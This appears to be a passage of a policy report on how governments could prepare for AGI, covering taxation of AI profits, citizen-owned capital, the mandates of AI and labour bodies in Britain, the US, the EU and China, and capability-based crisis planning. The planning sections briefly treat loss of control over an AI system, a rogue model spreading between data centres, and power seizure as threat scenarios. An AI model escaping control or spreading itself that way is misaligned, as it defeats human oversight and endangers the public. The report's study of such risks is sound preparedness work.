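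In proposals that appear in Anthropic's collection, the tax scholar David Gamage recommends treating a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and dividing its taxable profit according to where its customers are. This rule would be worth having even if AGI never came. Suppose an AI company makes £10 billion in profit worldwide and 8 per cent of its sales are in Britain, but it reports only £100 million of profit there. Under Gamage's approach, Britain could tax £800 million of the profit. The company could avoid the tax by giving up its British customers, but that would cost it far more than the tax. The rule works best if many countries adopt it, because otherwise two governments may tax the same profit, or neither may tax it.

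Governments can also tax land, which data centres need and which cannot move to a tax haven, and electricity, which is easy to measure. But natural resources have accounted for less than 5 per cent of income, so taxes on them could not replace taxes on pay unless that share rose a lot. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, has proposed selling a limited number of permits to build robots and computing hardware, and sharing the proceeds among citizens. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to pay before they built anything. But the proposal assumes that countries can agree on a limit, which makes it one of the least likely to be ready in time.

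### Owning the machines

A government could also arrange for citizens to own part of the capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the options by how much control they give people. With a basic income, citizens have only their political votes. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly. As the option with the most control, they imagine giving citizens devices that could shut down machines, as workers can now shut down a factory by striking. Trammell and Ho admit this sounds cartoonish.

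Control matters because a future government might stop paying. One theory is that democracy and welfare states grew partly because elites needed healthy, educated workers, and those workers could organise. If machines did the work, elites would lose that reason to keep people content. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, above all the elderly. But the elderly vote in large numbers, and most once paid taxes on their wages. Those who controlled the capital might think a generation that had never worked had a weaker claim to support.

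Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital because it is the only policy in their survey that changes ownership, and its payments rise automatically with profits. In their model, it reduces inequality whether or not AI takes over every task. They add that people must not be able to sell their holdings. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a small group of investors ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on sales prevents this but also stops people from selling shares to pay for an operation or start a business. A wealth fund avoids the problem, but citizens then have to trust the politicians who run it.

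Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no clear effect on total employment, although part-time work rose slightly. Replacing wages would take a much larger fund. Paying £16,000 a year to each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults from a 5 per cent return would require £17.6 trillion, more than the country's total wealth. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, held about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, but building it took three decades and large oil revenues.

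A smaller fund can still be useful whether or not AI meets expectations, if it buys a broad range of shares. If AI disappoints, the fund still earns an ordinary return, so little is lost. If AI makes companies enormously profitable, the fund grows just when people need the money. It gets that extra growth only if it buys before share prices reflect those profits, and investors may already have bid up the obvious AI companies too far.

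Many of these plans come from the AI companies themselves. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that such plans cannot work, because affected people usually have to force the powerful to accept a new social contract, and the public has not yet decided what it wants. Legislators can still use a good design from a company they distrust. But if a lasting share of the gains from AI depends on bargaining power, people who want that share should demand it while employers still need them.

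## Existing institutions and what they lack

A wealth fund or a wage insurance scheme needs an institution to propose it, pay for it and run it, and somebody has to notice in time that people need it. To act on foresight, an institution needs six things:

- **Mandate:** preparing for the problem is part of its job.
- **Information:** it can find out early what AI can do and what is happening to people.
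- **Skilled staff:** it employs people who understand that information.
- **Money:** it can pay for preparation as well as for reports.
- **Authority:** it can make companies or other public bodies act.
- **Route to a decision:** someone with power has to read its warnings and respond.

Few bodies have all six, but one can supply what another lacks, and a gap becomes serious when no other body fills it. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, had no authority, but the congressional committees that requested its studies did.

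### Britain's two kinds of expertise

The Government Office for Science has an unusually broad mandate. It advises the whole UK government, its AI scenarios cover jobs as well as safety, and the chief scientific adviser who leads it can speak to ministers directly. But departments can ignore the scenarios, and the office has no budget to act on them.

The AI Security Institute, a testing body within the technology ministry, knows much more about new models because companies let its staff examine some of them before release. Ministers set it up in 2023 without legal power to demand or block a model, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. In 2025 they changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and concentrated its work on crime and national security, and its remit does not include unemployment.

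In January 2026 the government filled the gap in the mandate by adding an AI and the Future of Work Unit with a panel of outside experts. The unit will still need the Treasury's agreement for anything expensive and the AI Security Institute's help to learn what the next models can do.

### The American testing centre

The United States also has a testing body, but it falls short on nearly every criterion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).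 The head of CAISSI's parent institute has also served as its acting director since then.

The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safe AI systems are. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Warnings could reach the president's advisers sooner this way, and the centre might get more money. But those advisers could tone down a finding they disliked, and outsiders would have no published version to compare it with.

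IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends giving the centre at least $84 million a year, roughly what Britain spends, and the power to advise senior officials directly. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for a president to close the centre, though it would still be small with a budget of $10 million. In November the centre still had that budget and no permanent director.

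Most of the responsibility for judging new models lies elsewhere. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Companies can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing.

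Outsiders cannot check a classified threshold. This one also concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could do the work of every accountant in the country but was poor at hacking. In August the government and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the rules, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

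### A "morally binding" accord

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 29 September, made "super intelligence" the official term for AI, but the new name does not give any agency more staff or power. Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

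The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

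This is a sensible design for a company, and the outside auditor is an improvement on self-assessment. But the warnings go no further than the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. ABC News reported that by November the government had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance. The accord also addresses dangerous models but not how safe ones might affect employment.

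Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". About two months after signing it, two of the six signatories asked for more restraint. On 1 December, OpenAI called for limits on how powerful superintelligence can become, and Anthropic wanted frontier development paced with safety measures, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

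### What American labour agencies can see

Unlike CAISI, the US Department of Labor is responsible for jobs, but it has much less expertise in AI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the department. The hub would publish regular analyses and plan for a range of scenarios, similar to the work of the UK's scenario team. The plan also directed the department to use existing funds for rapid retraining where it could, but a large new benefit would need an act of Congress.

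Layoff notice laws show how hard it is to find out whether automation is costing people their jobs. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. New York State's stricter law requires 90 days, and in March 2025 the state added a box to its notice form asking whether automation was a cause. Nearly a year later, no company had ticked it. Companies may have been telling the truth, but they have little to gain from ticking the box. Even an honest answer would give only 90 days' warning, much less than it takes to build a training programme.

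Congress has also ordered studies. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, required the National Academies to examine AI's effect on the workforce. Their report came out almost four years later, two years after ChatGPT's release.

Stronger laws are under discussion. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. The White House's competing proposal would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to an unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Depending on its wording, the override could end California's and New York's requirements to report serious incidents without setting up a federal agency to take over.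 After November's elections, Chamber of Progress, an industry-backed group, asked the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). None of these proposals is mainly about people who lose their jobs.

### Europe has the powers and lacks a plan

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office formal warnings.

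The EU AI Office has a narrower mandate than its powers suggest. The code of practice for the most capable models names four dangers to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mass unemployment is not among them, and national governments make most decisions about benefits and taxes.

The office also cannot make a foreign company supply a model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models after the American export-control decision described earlier. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that users had lost access abruptly, that Europe had no say, and that there was no means of appeal. A hospital or tax office that relied on one of those models would have had to find a replacement the same day.

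Negele and colleagues judged Europe unprepared for AGI. European companies' models trailed the best by 6 to 12 months, and Europe hosted about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They also found that officials had limited insight into progress in frontier AI, and that existing strategies did not fit together well enough to deal with AGI.

Negele and colleagues propose an AGI Preparedness Report, which the president of the European Commission would order. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and help keep the world stable. They want an independent lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing, a small team of experts, and a finished report within about six months. The lead author would present it to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders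 meet.

Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and head of the European Central Bank, drew wide attention, but his report took about a year to write. A year after it came out, the EU had fully carried out only about 11 per cent of its 383 recommendations, by one think tank's count. A famous author can get national leaders to hear a warning, but those leaders still have to agree on how to respond.

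Something like the final step may be coming. In September 2026 France and the Netherlands were looking forward to an "upcoming dedicated European Council on AI", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026). It isn't clear whether the Commission president has taken up the proposal for a report. Without a report, leaders could easily spend the meeting on computing power and European champions, which ministries and companies already argue for.

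A group of experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) between May and September, without funding or a commission from any government, company or EU institution. The few contributors from industry could comment but had no vote or veto, so the strategy could draw on companies' knowledge without giving them control. Its main theme is guaranteed access to frontier AI, which is easy to understand after the events of June.

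The strategy leaves out education, the distribution of gains from AI, and the future of democracy and civil society. Its contributors acknowledge that these questions are urgent, but a volunteer project can't cover everything. These are also the subjects on which Europe's AI Office has the least to offer, so neither fills the other's gaps.

### China can act quickly, if officials hear the bad news

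China's central government has authority over both AI and employment. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In the same document, it told officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. An emergency plan from earlier that year also covers risks from AI. Officials can order a company to change a product without waiting for a new law.

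These instructions can conflict. A local official who has to meet an adoption target has a reason to play down the resulting layoffs. When youth unemployment reached a record 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months, then resumed with a new method that left out students. The new method had reasonable arguments behind it, but withholding a figure at its peak makes it harder for anyone to raise the alarm. China may therefore be weakest at getting warnings to decision-makers, even though they would decide quickly.

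### Bodies that cannot compel anyone

The United Nations' scientific panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and its founding resolution directs them to summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. Countries can discuss its findings at a yearly meeting, first held in Geneva in July 2026. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a Commission official called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI. The panel could give countries that have no testing body of their own an assessment they trust, but it cannot require companies to show it anything.

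In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for three further measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Companies would have to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

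The last demand includes both a trigger and a process for reaching a decision, a combination most proposals lack. However, the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models, did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, though the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Canada and Germany could still refuse to buy models that had not been independently tested. That might influence companies, provided the buyers acted together and did not need the models too badly.

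Two economic organisations have better access to finance ministries. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects employment figures that can be compared across countries, and it published principles for AI in 2019. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in advanced economies. Its staff review most members' economies about once a year and discuss the results with the finance minister and the central bank. They could add an AI scenario to those reviews at little expense, and ask what would happen to tax revenue if pay fell by a tenth. Governments that aren't borrowing from the IMF could ignore its advice, but they would still have had to work out the effect on revenue.

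The table gives a rough judgement of each body against the whole range of AGI's consequences, from dangerous models to lost pay.

| | Mandate | Information | Skilled staff | Money | Authority | Route to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK Government Office for Science** | Broad | Mostly public | Yes | For studies only | None | Direct to ministers, who may ignore it |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Security | Early access, by agreement | Yes | About $80m a year | None over companies | Through its ministry |
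| **US CAISSI** | Standards and testing | By agreement | Too few | $10m a year | None | Informal, through the White House |
| **US labour agencies** | Jobs and benefits | Late, and little on AI | Strong on statistics | Mostly committed already | Under existing law | Congress, for anything large |
| **EU AI Office** | Safety and rights | Can demand it | Yes | Moderate | Strong over models, none over benefits | Formal alerts |
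| **China's central government** | Broad | Can demand it | Yes | Large | Strong | Short, if bad news gets through |
| **UN scientific panel** | Summarising evidence | Mostly public | Part-time experts | Small | None | Yearly meeting |
| **OECD** | Advice | Members' statistics | Yes | For studies only | None | Through ministries |
| **IMF** | Economic stability | Government accounts | Strong on economics | Can lend | Over borrowers | Regular country reviews |

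Outside China, nobody who sees new models early is responsible for jobs, so the people who are responsible find out about them when everyone else does. An inexpensive partial remedy would be for the AI Security Institute to brief the officials who run unemployment benefits whenever it tests a model that is much better at office work than the last one. The officials would gain some weeks of warning, and much more if companies also shared what they were planning to build.

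### One scenario, several regulators

Sector regulators often know their industries better than any AI body does. The Bank of England, for instance, asks large banks to calculate how much they would each lose in the same hypothetical recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 8.5 per cent and house prices fell by 28 per cent. In January 2026 a committee of MPs called for tests specific to AI.

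The Bank could use the Transformation Economy scenario, in which many office workers lose their jobs and only half find new ones. The figures below are invented and describe a bank with 100,000 mortgages.

| | Ordinary recession | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who lose their job | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those who stop paying | 20% | 40% |
| Loss on each of those mortgages | £30,000 | £60,000 |
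| **Total loss** | **£30 million** | **£240 million** |

Job losses among borrowers double because well-paid office workers are more likely to have mortgages. The share of these unemployed borrowers who stop paying also doubles, because they stay out of work longer. The loss on each unpaid mortgage doubles because many people in the same commuter towns are selling at once. Together, these changes make total losses eight times as large.

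If the average mortgage is £200,000, the extra £210 million is about 1 per cent of the bank's £20 billion of lending. The Bank of England could give the bank five years to raise its capital by that amount. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Bank of England already has the legal power, the loan data, the staff and a committee that meets regularly to make such decisions. It passes all six tests for this problem, mostly because of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

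But a bank could also protect itself by refusing mortgages to accountants, which would push down house prices before anyone had lost a job to AI. A regulator that looked only at banks might count this as a success.

Other regulators could find similar conflicts by using the same scenario. England's university regulator might expect 50,000 displaced office workers to retrain as nurses, and judge universities' finances on that basis, while the health department might be planning to hire fewer nurses because income tax receipts have fallen. Each plan is reasonable alone, but comparing them would show officials that thousands of people were about to train for nursing jobs that had no funding.

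Some consequences of AGI fall outside every regulator's remit. The UK's medicines regulator can keep an unsafe diagnostic tool off the market, but it has no power over hospitals that respond to a safe one by training fewer radiologists. If that proved to be a mistake, it would take a decade to correct. Schools are also slow to change. England's next national curriculum is due to start in 2028, and a child who begins secondary school that year will leave at 18 in 2035. The education department has to decide what to teach before it knows which scenario is right, so it would do better to favour subjects and skills that are useful in most of them.

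### Planning for functions instead of events

Regulators who share a scenario still depend on someone having thought of the right one. Emergency planners can partly avoid this problem by listing what they would need to do in many different crises, such as finding out who is in charge or getting money to people. Defence and homeland security planners have used this approach for years, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

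They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, a seizure of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives up to eight scenarios per kind and 28 in total. They then list 65 capabilities, each combining a function, such as "contain", with a target, such as a deployed model.

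For each capability in each scenario, they ask three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is

$$\frac{\text{scenarios where it is needed, effectiveness} \ge 2 \text{ and side effects} \le 2}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

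so a capability ranks highly if it helps in many futures without doing much damage. Nobody has to estimate how likely any of them is.

Governments often need to coordinate in a crisis, but coordination seldom decides the outcome. In a pilot ranking of capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

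The pilot also suggests that a partly prepared government may be hardly better off than an unprepared one. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities that the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would be

$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$$

These results are tentative because the researchers supplied the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. "Mobilising institutions" is also so broad that it is almost certain to be useful, so its high rank is unsurprising. The specific capabilities are more informative for a government because somebody can check whether it has, for example, the legal power to shut down a data centre.

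The method did expose gaps in British planning. The government's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk expected less than once in 100,000 years. The public risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure instead of a possible emergency. Mengesha and colleagues think AI could fit into a separate yearly review that tests 23 of the government's emergency capabilities, but no department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. They suggest two inexpensive steps for governments: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and checking whether officials know whom to call at the AI companies.

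### The pandemic Britain planned for

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was written for influenza, which had long been at the top of the risk register. Officials had assumed they could not stop a new disease from spreading, so they planned to cope with the illness and deaths and did little to prepare mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

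Capability-based planning would have helped with this, because a planner who compared several diseases would have found that testing and tracing were useful against most of them. Planning only for influenza, the most likely pandemic, could easily lead someone to decide that testing and tracing were unnecessary, because influenza spreads too fast for them to do much good.

In February 2016 UK officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease like Covid-19, in an exercise called Alice, which showed the need for plans on quarantine and contact tracing. A much larger influenza exercise that October, Cygnus, produced 22 lessons, of which the government had fully dealt with eight by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. Better scenarios would not have fixed this, because nobody with authority had to respond to the warnings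 that already existed.

Capability ratings can also be badly wrong. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their ability to deal with epidemics, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then lost a larger share of their populations to Covid-19 than many other rich countries. The index measured things like laboratories and plans better than whether leaders would use them quickly or have the public's trust.

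South Korea is a more encouraging case. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, it changed its rules so that companies could get new tests approved quickly and contact tracers could use phone and payment records. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, it was testing large numbers of people within weeks. These capabilities were reusable, although the country was also lucky that its next epidemic resembled the last.

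The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six. The same rule would suit AI crisis games. If a department learned from a game that emergency payments take six months, having to publish an action plan would make it much harder to leave the payment software unchanged.

### A change with no first day

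Some capabilities that governments used during the pandemic would also be useful if AI gradually reduced work. On 20 March 2020 the UK government announced that it would pay most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. Employers could claim a month later, and the scheme eventually covered 11.7 million jobs. This was possible because employers had been reporting each worker's pay to the tax office every payday since 2013. That reporting system, which was not designed for a pandemic, could also support a negative income tax or wage insurance. Pandemic support also had gaps that would matter again with AI, since many freelancers and newly self-employed people got little or nothing.

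The furlough policy is much less suited to job losses from AI than its payment system is. The scheme cost about £70 billion over 18 months, and it made sense because most of the jobs were going to come back. If AI has replaced a team of translators, paying their employer to keep them on only delays their search for other jobs, unless the government has decided that they should have an income whether or not they work.

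| Capability | In a sudden AI crisis | In a slow loss of work |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | Companies or hackers' victims report it within hours or days | Takes years of surveys, and people dispute the cause |
| Putting someone in charge | One department leads for weeks | Several departments share the work for decades |
| Paying people quickly | Helps if an attack shuts businesses | Helps, but the payments may never end |
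| Containing the cause | Shutting down a model or data centre | Little use, since nothing has escaped |
| Using emergency powers | Sometimes justified, briefly | Hard to justify. Lasting change needs ordinary laws and taxes |

Comparing many futures still works for slow change, but the researchers' questions would need rewriting. The question "Could a government improvise this in time?" has a clear answer when a rogue model is spreading between data centres, but not when graduate hiring falls by 3 per cent a year. The researchers' ratings also depend on broad agreement about what a good outcome is. Nearly everyone wants to stop a pandemic, but those who gain when income shifts from workers to shareholders may prefer to let the shift continue.

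Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers, so governments cannot use their method to decide when to act. In a pandemic, the first hospital admissions help show when to act. A gradual loss of work has no equivalent signal. Each month's figures look much like the last, so ministers can always wait for another set. A legislature would have to choose the trigger itself, for example by naming a department to take charge once the share of recent graduates in work has fallen by five percentage points.
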